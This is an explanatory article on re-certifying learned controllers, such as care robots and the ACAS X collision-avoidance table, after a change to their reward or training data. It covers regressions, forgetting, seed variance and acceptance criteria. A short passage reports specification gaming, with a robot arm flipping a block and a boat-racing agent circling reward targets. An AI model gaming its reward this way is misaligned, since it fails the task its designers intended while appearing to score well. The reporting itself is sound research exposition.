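# Re-certifying a learned controller after a change to its reward or training data

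## What a learned controller is and what it means to certify one

A learned controller is a program, produced by training or computed optimisation, that chooses actions for a physical or software system. An ordinary control program consists of rules that a programmer wrote one by one. Engineers use learned controllers in autonomous vehicles, industrial control and healthcare. Many are neural networks, and some are large tables of numbers. Somebody has to test a controller and decide whether it is good enough before anyone relies on it, and again whenever it changes. When a learned controller fails, engineers usually change the score or the examples used in training and train a different program, rather than edit the existing one directly.

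### How a reward function becomes a policy

In reinforcement learning, a common form of such training, the controller tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number after each action. The formula behind these numbers is the *reward function*. (A *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed, so training makes it small instead of large.) Over a run of n steps the rewards add up to a total

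G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the controller to make the average of G as high as possible. The product is a *policy*, the mapping from what the controller observes to what it does, and one training run yields one policy.

Most reward functions are weighted sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward has one component for reaching the cube, one for lifting it and one for holding it. With a weight on each it reads

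R = w₁·R_reach + w₂·R_lift + w₃·R_hold

and each weighted component is a *reward term*. A reward that paid only for a completed hold would be closer to what the designer wants, but an untrained arm hardly ever completes one, so training would have very little to work with. The terms for reaching and lifting pay for progress along the way. Engineers mostly find such terms and weights by experiment: they propose a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and revise the reward. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92% reported designing their most recent reward function by trial and error.

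Suppose the trained arm lifts the cube and drops it at once. If a programmer had written the arm's movements by hand, she would correct the lines that open the gripper and leave the lines that control the reach unchanged. The engineer with a reward function raises w₃ instead. This changes the objective, and training then produces a new policy, which may also change how the arm reaches for the cube. Neither training from scratch nor starting from the old policy is enough by itself to confine the change to the moment after the lift. Similarly, when a controller learns from examples, the engineer adds examples of the situation that went wrong, and the next training run can alter behaviour in situations that the new examples do not show.

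### The reward function and the task metric

What users want from a controller needs a measure of its own, the *task metric*, which engineers define independently of the reward function. For the cube it could be the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so that eight successes in ten attempts give 0.8. A formula that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* takes over from earlier work shows how the two fit together. The best reward function R* is

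R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that the training procedure A produces under reward R, F is the task metric, and E stands for the average over the chance elements in training and testing. The total reward G appears nowhere in it. A reward function is good if the policy it leads to does the task well, however many points that policy collects.

A policy can collect a lot of reward and still fail at the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. In a boat-racing game, designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the best policy became to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Task metrics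 can have similar gaps. A metric for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, for example, would miss excessive force if it counted only successful scratches. In a simulation of this task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own hand-designed measure, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

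The distinction matters most when the reward changes, because total reward before the change and total reward after it are on different scales. Booth and colleagues use a small test world in which a simulated agent moves about a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, and the reward function assigns one number to each of four conditions, which are hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. A run with 50, 50, 10 and 90 steps in these conditions has a task metric of 100. If the reward is one point for every step without hunger, the run also totals 100 points, ignoring the discount. If the four numbers are instead −0.05, −0.01, 1.0 and 0.5, which earlier researchers had found to work best in a version of this world, the same run totals 52, even though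 the agent's behavior is unchanged.

Total reward can also overstate how well the agent performs the task. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for having eaten, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. Total reward then climbs towards its maximum while the task metric stays at zero. Such mistakes are common even among specialists. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world, 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues also warn that researchers often use the reward function to measure success.

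To determine whether the controller has improved, an engineer needs a fixed measure that is independent of both the old and the new reward functions. Scoring both policies under one of those rewards puts their totals on the same scale, but the engineer has just judged the old reward inadequate, and the new one favours the policy trained on it.

### A care robot before and after a fix

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) opens with a robot that has to reach a patient's bed within a time limit after an alarm. The robot may be at its charging station, in the living room or elsewhere in the home when the alarm sounds. It arrives in time from almost everywhere, but from the kitchen it loiters. The engineers trace the fault to the neural network, which they adjust. The robot now comes promptly from the kitchen, but the repair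 may have worsened its trip from the living room.

A controller's *operating envelope* is the full range of conditions in which it is approved to work. For this robot, the envelope covers every place where it might be when the alarm sounds and, in a fuller account, the lighting, the furniture and the state of the battery. A *cell* is one region of the envelope that engineers test and report separately, such as the kitchen. Engineers have to judge how finely to divide the envelope. In an experiment with a simulated underwater vehicle, Lu and colleagues divided the possible starting positions and headings into 2,000 rectangles, each a tenth of a metre by one degree. Larger cells take less work to check because there are fewer of them, but a single bad starting point makes the whole cell count as failed, so the results don't show the good starting points around it.

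The *acceptance criteria* are the thresholds on the task metrics that a controller must meet before use, and engineers set them in advance. Suppose the robot must arrive in time in at least 95 of 100 trials from each room. The old controller succeeds in 98 trials from the charging station, 99 from the living room and 40 from the kitchen. Engineers then retrain it with a *targeted fix*, a change to reward or training data meant to remove one known failure. Afterwards the counts are 98, 88 and 97. The new controller passes a test of the kitchen alone, and the average over the three rooms rises from 79 to just over 94, but the living room has dropped below the threshold. This is a *regression*, a case or cell in which the old controller passed and the new one fails or does worse.

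Lu and colleagues' strictest demand on a repair is that S must lie inside S′, where S is the set of starting points from which the old controller succeeds and S′ is the same set for the new controller. The repair may add successes but may not lose any. This standard is demanding because a home contains infinitely many starting points and testers can try only some of them. In practice, engineers repeat a fixed set of test scenarios, the *regression suite*, after every change. They may also allow a *margin*, the largest loss on a metric that they will treat as no loss, if they state it beforehand. With a margin of two trials in a hundred, a fall from 99 to 98 in the living room would pass and the fall to 88 would not.

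*Re-certification* means testing the changed controller against the original acceptance criteria and deciding again whether it may go into use. If engineers lower the living-room threshold to 85 after seeing the new counts, they are no longer testing against the original criteria.

### ACAS X and the legal sense of certification

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its logic is a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance by minimising a cost function. This function serves the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning, although the table is not a neural network and is not trained by trial and error.

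*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that a collision carries a large cost, while issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction each carries a smaller one, so that the system protects the aircraft without bothering pilots more than it must. The computer works backwards in time from a possible collision. It calculates the expected cost of every available advisory for each combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time remaining. In flight, the system looks up the current situation, allowing for sensor error, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

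ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS, a system of hand-written if-then rules. Hand-written rules do not keep the effects of a change local either. According to Katz and colleagues, any change to the TCAS rules or their parameters could shift collision risk and alert rate far from the intended spot, in ways that were hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate although it contained only a few changes. Still, a reviewer of a TCAS revision could read the changed lines of pseudocode. ACAS X developers instead choose models and cost parameters, and when a revision changes a single cost, a reviewer can infer little about where the recomputed table will recommend something new.

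The developers judge the result by measures outside the cost function. The main safety metric is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system in use divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The definition of the risk ratio doesn't include the costs in the table, so developers can use it to compare versions of ACAS X after a change of costs, as they did through nine rounds of tuning. They can also use it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, which has no cost function.

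In aviation, certification is also a legal act. Standards bodies publish the performance a collision-avoidance system must reach and the tests for it. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration turn these standards into instructions for manufacturers, and a manufacturer that demonstrates compliance receives approval to install its equipment on a given type of aircraft. ACAS X has come through much of this process. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* (2026) reports that US and European regulators have acted to permit it in commercial airspace, and that European Union legislation accepts the airliner version as an alternative to version 7.1 of the older system. A care robot or a software agent may face no comparable authority, and its builders may make the decision themselves, but the engineering problem is the same.

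Uploading a new ACAS X table to an aircraft is easy, and retraining a neural network can be similarly routine. Finding out what the new version does is harder. For ACAS X, Katz and colleagues list the resources needed to rerun the simulations after every update among the difficulties of tuning. Testing only the failure that prompted the change is not enough. Trials in the kitchen don't include trips from the living room, and the fix has replaced the policy used for both. To work out what they have to show again after a targeted fix, engineers first need to understand how a change aimed at one situation affects others.

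## Why a change aimed at one failure alters behaviour elsewhere

A change to the reward or the training data can alter behaviour in distant situations in at least five ways. A reward term may apply in more places than the engineer intended, and a penalty in one place changes decisions made earlier. Both effects follow from the objective, so they occur even in an exactly computed table, as in ACAS X. Training a neural network adds three more: the network uses the same parameters in every situation, new behaviour or new data changes which situations it trains on, and the outcome depends partly on chance.

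### A reward term applies wherever its condition holds

Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reproduces a reward function for driving from a 2019 paper. It subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.25 for each lane change, and adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle. Suppose the trained car changes lanes needlessly on an empty road, and an engineer raises the lane-change penalty from 0.25 to 1. The penalty applies to every lane change, whatever the reason, so it also quadruples for moving over to avoid a stopped lorry. Overtaking with a single lane change used to earn a net 0.25 on these two terms and now loses 0.5.

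The damage is easier to count in a simplified collision-avoidance system that makes one decision per encounter, whether to alert the pilot. An alert costs c and, by assumption, removes the risk. A collision costs C = 10,000. If the probability of a collision is p, silence has an expected cost of pC, so the controller alerts when

pC > c, or p > c/C

With c = 10, the threshold is 0.001. If pilots complain of nuisance alerts and the engineers double c to 20, the threshold rises to 0.002.

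For 10,000 encounters with a collision probability of 0.0015 each and a collision penalty of 10,000, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.0015 × 10,000 = 15 per encounter. The controller alerted every time when the alert penalty c was 10, but it stays silent every time now that c is 20. The change removes 10,000 alerts and leads on average to 10,000 × 0.0015 = 15 collisions. The pilots may have been complaining about different encounters, such as those near one busy airport, but c applies to every alert. A count of nuisance alerts would still show a large improvement, because about 9,985 of the removed alerts would have been for encounters that end without a collision anyway.

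The computation is correct. At a penalty of 20 each, 10,000 alerts total 200,000, while 15 collisions total 150,000, so not alerting gives the smaller total penalty. The decision depends only on the ratio c/C, so doubling the alert penalty has the same effect as halving the collision penalty. The change also adds collisions if alerts do not remove all risk. If a fraction q of the risk remains after an alert, the controller compares c + qpC with pC, and the threshold becomes c/((1 − q)C). For q = 0.1, doubling the alert penalty raises the threshold from about 0.0011 to 0.0022. The collision risk in the same 10,000 encounters lies between these values, so the change adds 13.5 collisions instead of 15. A real system decides repeatedly during an encounter and can also alert too late, a fault that testers found in ACAS X.

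Knox describes how a reward function, together with a discount factor and a set of starting states, ranks all possible policies by expected return. Each change to the reward may alter that ranking, and the new top policy may differ from the old one in situations unrelated to the failure that prompted the change.

### A penalty changes the decisions that lead up to it

A controller that maximises total reward has to value an action by what follows from it as well as by its immediate reward. The *Bellman equation* expresses this. In the notation of Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it reads

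Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Q* is the total reward the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Because Q* at one state depends on Q* at the next, changing the reward in one state alters the values of the states that lead to it, and of the states that lead to those.

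Suppose the care robot loses one point per step, without discounting. The bed is six steps from its charging station through the living room and nine steps along a corridor. The robot's wheels sometimes catch on the living-room rug, so the engineers add a penalty of 5 for crossing it. This lowers the value of the last state before the rug by 5, and the value of the state before that by the same amount, as long as the robot has no better way round. The living-room route from the charging station is now worth −11 and the corridor route −9, so the robot takes the corridor. Its decision at the charging station has changed, although the reward there is the same. If the time limit is eight steps, the robot now reaches the bed late from the charging station, when it used to arrive on time.

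The penalty also doesn't remove the original fault everywhere. A robot that starts in the living room, four steps from the bed, still crosses the rug, because that route totals −9, while going back through the charging station and along the corridor totals −11.

Discounting weakens the effect with distance, though slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 5 still counts as about 1.8 a hundred steps earlier. How far the change spreads also depends on the other routes available. Any state from which the robot must pass the charging station loses only 3 points, because the corridor limits the loss. An engineer can't predict these effects from the reward function alone, because they depend on the layout of the home and the length of every other route.

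### Shared parameters and catastrophic forgetting

A neural network computes its output for every situation from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas a table has a separate entry for each situation. Changing the network's parameters to correct its output in one situation can therefore change its output in others. For example, a simple controller might compute its output as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its parameters and x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings. The readings are (1, 1) in the kitchen and (1, 0) in the living room. If training on kitchen examples adds 0.1 to each parameter, the output rises by 0.2 in the kitchen and by 0.1 in the living room, even though training included no living-room examples. In a place where the readings are (1, −1), the two changes would cancel and the output would stay the same.

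Larger networks behave the same way for small training steps. How much the output shifts at an untrained input depends on how far the parameters that matter there overlap with those that matter at the trained input. The training data no longer contains living-room examples, which would have pulled the output back, so nothing in training corrects the drift. Lu and colleagues describe starting points as competing with one another, because a network of limited capacity may have no parameter setting that works for all of them.

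Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes it from backward transfer, in which training on new data improves performance on old tasks. Shared parameters make both possible, so retraining a controller for the kitchen might also improve its performance in the living room.

Training a robot on new tasks can make it lose most of its ability to do earlier ones. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a simulation with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After further training on expert demonstrations of new tasks, the robot succeeded in 93% of attempts at those tasks, but its success rate on tasks it had learned earlier fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. In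 a second experiment, after training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, a robot relied more on camera images and followed written instructions less well.

How much a policy forgets depends on the training method, though the evidence on this is disputed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a language model on three tasks and a robot policy to pick up a can, then tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. At equal success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old abilities.

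Shenfeld and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training by how far each moves the policy. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. Suppose a policy chooses action A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps the same ratio of A to B, choosing A about 86% of the time and B 14%. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct choices among those the policy already makes, so it tends to end up close to the original policy. Supervised training on examples that happen to show only B moves the policy all the way to B. In a small image-recognition test, the divergence from the old policy, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the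 variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed examples in the small test that kept the divergence as low as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they too attribute it to training on the model's own outputs. Their simulations show that this advantage can reverse. They represented a policy as a probability curve and trained it towards a new target until its overlap with that target had risen by 0.9. When the curve had a single peak, the policy lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour under the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning, and 0.64 under the one that corresponds to supervised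 training. With two peaks, it lost 0.12 under the supervised objective, while the reinforcement learning objective left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the curve with two peaks. Many small controllers output one preferred steering angle or motor force with some random spread, which is closer to a single peak, so the advantage of reinforcement learning may not carry over to them.

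*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) objects that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting than researchers usually report if they choose its settings with retention in mind. Chen and colleagues did try a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This reduced forgetting, but the model fell short on the new task even after more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs, and a gap remained. Tuning clearly helps, but how much forgetting it can prevent is still open. All three papers agree that supervised training causes the most forgetting when engineers press hardest for gains on the new task, as they are likely to do when they have a known failure to remove.

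A model can also have a low forgetting score and still get worse at some tasks. Chen and colleagues define the score as the average loss of accuracy over all the other tasks, so a gain of 20 points on one task would cancel a loss of 20 points on another.

A short retraining run does not guarantee safety either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with small language models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, then on sentences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The models quickly stopped producing the old patterns, but the internal information behind those patterns persisted until much later in training. Engineers may therefore be able to restore a lost behaviour with little effort, but for certification it counts as missing as soon as the controller stops showing it.

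### A changed policy practises other situations

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. If the care robot starts to spend most of its time in the corridor, it collects little experience in the living room. Its living-room behaviour then gets little correction while the shared parameters continue to change. The new policy may also enter situations that the old one never reached, such as the far end of the corridor in the dark, and tests of the old policy did not cover those.

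Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task's states into CLOSE, which the controller reaches soon after it starts, and FAR, which it can reach only by getting through CLOSE. Early training consists almost entirely of CLOSE states, while performance on FAR decays. They name slight changes in the reward as one common cause of this decay. A policy that was good under the old reward is slightly wrong under the new one, so early training corrects it on CLOSE while it loses its skill on FAR.

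In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt from a wall and push another object around a wall, all in a single attempt. The policy could already do the last two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost them before it had learned the first two, and it did no better overall than a policy trained from scratch. With an added penalty for departing from the old policy in states stored from its earlier training, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. This supports the view that forgetting caused the failure, because the penalty only preserved the arm's old behaviour on the last two tasks.

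The result was similar in the computer game NetHack. The initial policy scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with a penalty of this kind raised the score to about 10,000. One later level requires the player to solve a puzzle that brings no immediate reward. The policy lost its ability to solve it because other behaviour earned more reward in the short term.

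Different starting conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute their result to reinforcement learning reweighting actions that the old policy already takes with some probability. The robot arm had to learn two tasks it could not do at all, so its policy probably had to change much more. A small correction to a competent controller is closer to the case Shenfeld and colleagues describe, while a fix that requires a new skill is closer to the robot arm's.

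Supervised training has a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a training set holds 9,000 examples, 3,000 of them from the living room, and engineers add 6,000 from the kitchen. No examples are removed, but the living-room share falls from a third to a fifth, and the shares of all other situations change too. If the number of training steps stays the same, the network trains on living-room examples 40% less often, and errors on them count for less in the average that training minimises.

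### Another random seed gives another policy

Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial parameters and to choose which actions to try. A *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. Two runs with different seeds produce different policies even if the reward, data and code are identical, so part of what looks like the effect of a fix may come from retraining.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough to reject the hypothesis that they came from the same distribution (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Anyone who believed that the groups had used different reward functions would have concluded that one was better. This was one split on one benchmark,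 so it shows that such a result can happen but not how often.

Training results still vary with the random seed in current tools. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a simulator that always produces the same next state from the same state and action. The paper reports ten runs training a controller to hover, five with the same seed and five with different seeds, with everything else kept fixed. The learning curves coincided in the five runs that shared a seed but spread widely in the other five.

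Engineers cannot isolate the effect of a new reward just by fixing the random seed, partly because results also depend on hardware and software. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes code that gave identical results every time on one machine but different results on a second machine with another graphics processor, operating system and set of software libraries. A more basic problem arises even on a single machine. A new reward changes the first update to the network, the policy then tries different actions, and the same random numbers are applied to different situations, so the old and new runs diverge from their shared starting point. In the earlier example, the care robot's successes from the living room fell from 99 to 88 in 100 trials. The engineers could attribute that fall to the fix only after training several policies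 under each reward.

Retraining from scratch can also produce consistently worse policies even when the reward is unchanged. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues trained a reward network on comparisons between pieces of behaviour while a policy trained on the same reward. They then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from random starting parameters. In their running-robot experiments, training the first policy for longer improved it but made the later policies worse. They suspect that a skilled first policy supplied mostly examples of good running, so the learned reward guided untrained policies poorly. Engineers who change one term of such a reward and restart training may therefore see a decline that the changed term did not cause.

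### How much a reward change can cost

A mathematical bound does exist on the harm that a small change of reward can do, under ideal conditions. Suppose the old reward r₁ and the new reward r₂ differ by at most e at any step. Over a long run, the total for any fixed policy π can then change by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

Let π₁ be the best policy under the old reward and π₂ the best under the new one, and write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the expected totals of a policy π under each. Three steps lead to the bound:

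V₁(π₂) ≥ V₂(π₂) − e/(1 − γ)

V₂(π₂) ≥ V₂(π₁)

V₂(π₁) ≥ V₁(π₁) − e/(1 − γ)

The first and third lines apply the limit above to π₂ and π₁. The middle line holds because π₂ is the best policy under the new reward. Together they give

V₁(π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁) − 2e/(1 − γ)

so the new policy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) when the old reward scores it. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves the same result for every starting state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derive a related limit for a controller that chooses its actions by slightly wrong values.

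With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the bound is 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound still allows a loss of a fifth of that total. A targeted fix usually changes the reward by more than 0.1 in the states it concerns. A penalty of 5 gives a bound of 1,000, which is ten times the largest possible total and therefore guarantees nothing.

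The bound is loose because it assumes the largest reward difference at every step, whereas a targeted fix changes the reward in only a few states. The same three-step argument gives a tighter limit of e(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the expected discounted numbers of steps that the old and new policies spend in the affected states. But engineers can't know n₂ until they have trained the new policy and started testing it.

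Both versions assume that training finds the best policy for each reward, which it rarely does with a network. If the new policy falls short of the best by an amount d, the possible loss grows by d, and engineers usually can't measure d. The more serious limitation is that the bound applies to reward and not to the task metric. In the alert example, each of the 10,000 encounters used to score 10 under the old cost function and now scores 15 under that same function, a loss of 5. For a single decision with e = 10, the bound allows a loss of 20, so the change stays well within the bound even though it leads to 15 collisions.

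### Potential-based shaping, the exception

Rewards for progress, like those for reaching and lifting the cube, are a form of *reward shaping*. Shaping can go badly wrong, although there is one way to add reward terms without changing which policies are best. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist that, in the first experiments, was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

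Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids this. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state and adds to each step the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

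The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a long run with γ below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero. In a task that ends, the engineer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, that leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

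Klassen works through a small, undiscounted version of the bicycle problem. Four states lie in a row. Each move between them has a reward of −1, and the step from the last state to the goal has a reward of 100, so a direct ride from the first state earns 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move between states raises that move's reward to 2 but leaves a backward move at −1. The cyclist then gains 1 each time it rides forward and back, and can repeat this without limit and never reach the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal, a backward move has a reward of −4. Riding forward and back then loses 2, as it did before any bonus, and every route from the first state to the goal earns 9 more than it did originally.

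Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation of the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can change the best policy in some environment. Knox points out that even adding the same constant to every step's reward can change it, unless all runs from a given state have the same length. Otherwise a positive constant rewards longer runs, and a negative one rewards ending the run early, however it ends.

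Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so it cannot stop the care robot loitering in the kitchen if loitering earns the most reward. A potential that rises towards the door may be the right fix if the robot loiters because it rarely found the way out during training. Knox's review covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of which used some form of shaping. He examined eight of the 13 in detail and found that none used a recognised safe method.

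Even a correct potential can lead to a different policy. The theorem compares the best possible policies, but training stops after a limited number of steps and may not have reached one. Engineers add the shaping term to change what training finds in that time. The term alters the numbers the network has to fit and the actions that look promising early on, which changes the states the policy visits and practises. Henderson and colleagues observed the same gap between theory and training when they multiplied every reward by a positive constant. This simpler change leaves the best policy unchanged, yet in their tests it had large and inconsistent effects on one deep-learning algorithm, which failed to learn the running task at all when the constant was below 0.01. A policy trained with a potential-based term therefore needs the same tests as any other new policy.

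## Setting acceptance criteria before the change

A targeted fix can change behaviour anywhere in the operating envelope, so the acceptance criteria for the new controller have to cover the whole envelope. Engineers should write the criteria before training the controller, so that they aren't tempted to lower a threshold after seeing the results.

Practice is often looser than this. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine automated-driving practitioners from nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). One stressed judging results against requirements set before a test campaign. Two relied partly on engineering experience when they could not tell whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources influenced how much they tested. None reported a generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough.

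### Criteria that fit every later version

A criterion can stay valid after the reward changes only if it doesn't depend on the reward. A task metric such as arrival within the time limit qualifies, but some indirect measures depend on the controller in a less obvious way. Collisions are rare, so engineers sometimes count a more frequent event that precedes them. Suppose a car may have at most one collision per 10 million kilometres because of late detections, and one late detection in 1,000 ends in a collision. The limit is then one late detection per 10,000 kilometres, which takes much less driving to check.

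However, the figure of one in 1,000 comes from the old controller. If the retrained car brakes more gently, more of its late detections may end in collisions, so it could meet the limit on late detections while exceeding the limit on collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that there is no established method for adjusting such values when they come from earlier systems. Engineers should keep the collision limit as the criterion and recalculate the limit on late detections for each version.

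Each cell needs its own floor, the lowest acceptable value of the metric there, because an average can hide a regression like the one in the care robot's living room. A region with no tests should not count as part of the approved envelope. The criteria also need an overall figure. If the floor in every room were 90 successes in 100, a robot that succeeded exactly 90 times in each would pass and still fail one alarm in ten. The overall figure is a weighted average

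P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where pᵢ is the success rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of use that falls in that cell. The weights have to stay fixed as well. After the fix, the care robot's success rates were 98% from the charging station, 88% from the living room and 97% from the kitchen. With equal weights, P is 94.3%. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, it is 95.7%, so the same results fail an overall floor of 95% under one weighting and pass it under the other.

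Engineers also have to freeze the simulator, the scenarios and the scoring code. Suppose a programmer changes the scoring code so that the robot has to touch the bed instead of coming within half a metre of it. Every controller's success rate falls, so a team that compares the new controller's result with the old controller's stored result would wrongly blame the fix. To avoid this, the team needs the exact versions of the simulator, scenarios and scoring code, and a copy of the old controller that still runs.

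A frozen scenario should include its random events. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state and a key that determines all randomness in the simulation. With both fixed, a policy that always takes its most probable action produces the same run every time.

Engineers may still have to replace a frozen simulator if it proves inaccurate. Song and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly described differences between simulation and real driving, such as how materials reflect light. If the engineers switch to a better simulator, they have to run the old controller in it too before comparing the old and new controllers.

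### A floor, a reference system or the previous version

An *absolute floor* is a fixed number, such as 95 successes in 100 trials. The automotive safety standard ISO 21448 gives an example in collisions per distance. A floor stays the same between releases, and testers can apply it without running any other system. But somebody has to justify the number, and a controller at 99% can lose four points without falling below 95%. The appropriate number also depends on the test scenarios, since a harder set lowers every controller's score.

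An acceptance criterion can require the controller to do no worse than a *reference system*, such as a human driver or an older product, in the same conditions. This avoids some of the argument over what numbers to set, because people already live with the reference system's level of risk, and a hard scenario is hard for both. The first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, take this approach. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

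The reference can be poor in some cells, though. If human drivers often crash in dense fog, a controller that crashes equally often passes. The choice of human drivers also matters, because average crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees used prescribed certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard.

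The easiest comparison to arrange is with the *previous version*. It needs no outside system, and it reveals a loss in a cell that is still well above its floor. Used alone, it allows small losses to add up. With a margin m, each release may score up to m below the one before, so after n releases the only guarantee is

pₙ ≥ p₀ − n·m

Suppose the margin is 1 point and a controller that starts with a 97% success rate loses 0.5 points with every release. The next five releases have success rates of 96.5, 96, 95.5, 95 and 94.5%. Each passes the comparison with the one before it, yet the fifth is below an original floor of 95%. Comparing each release with the first version, using the same margin, would have stopped the third release, because 95.5% is more than 1 point below 97%.

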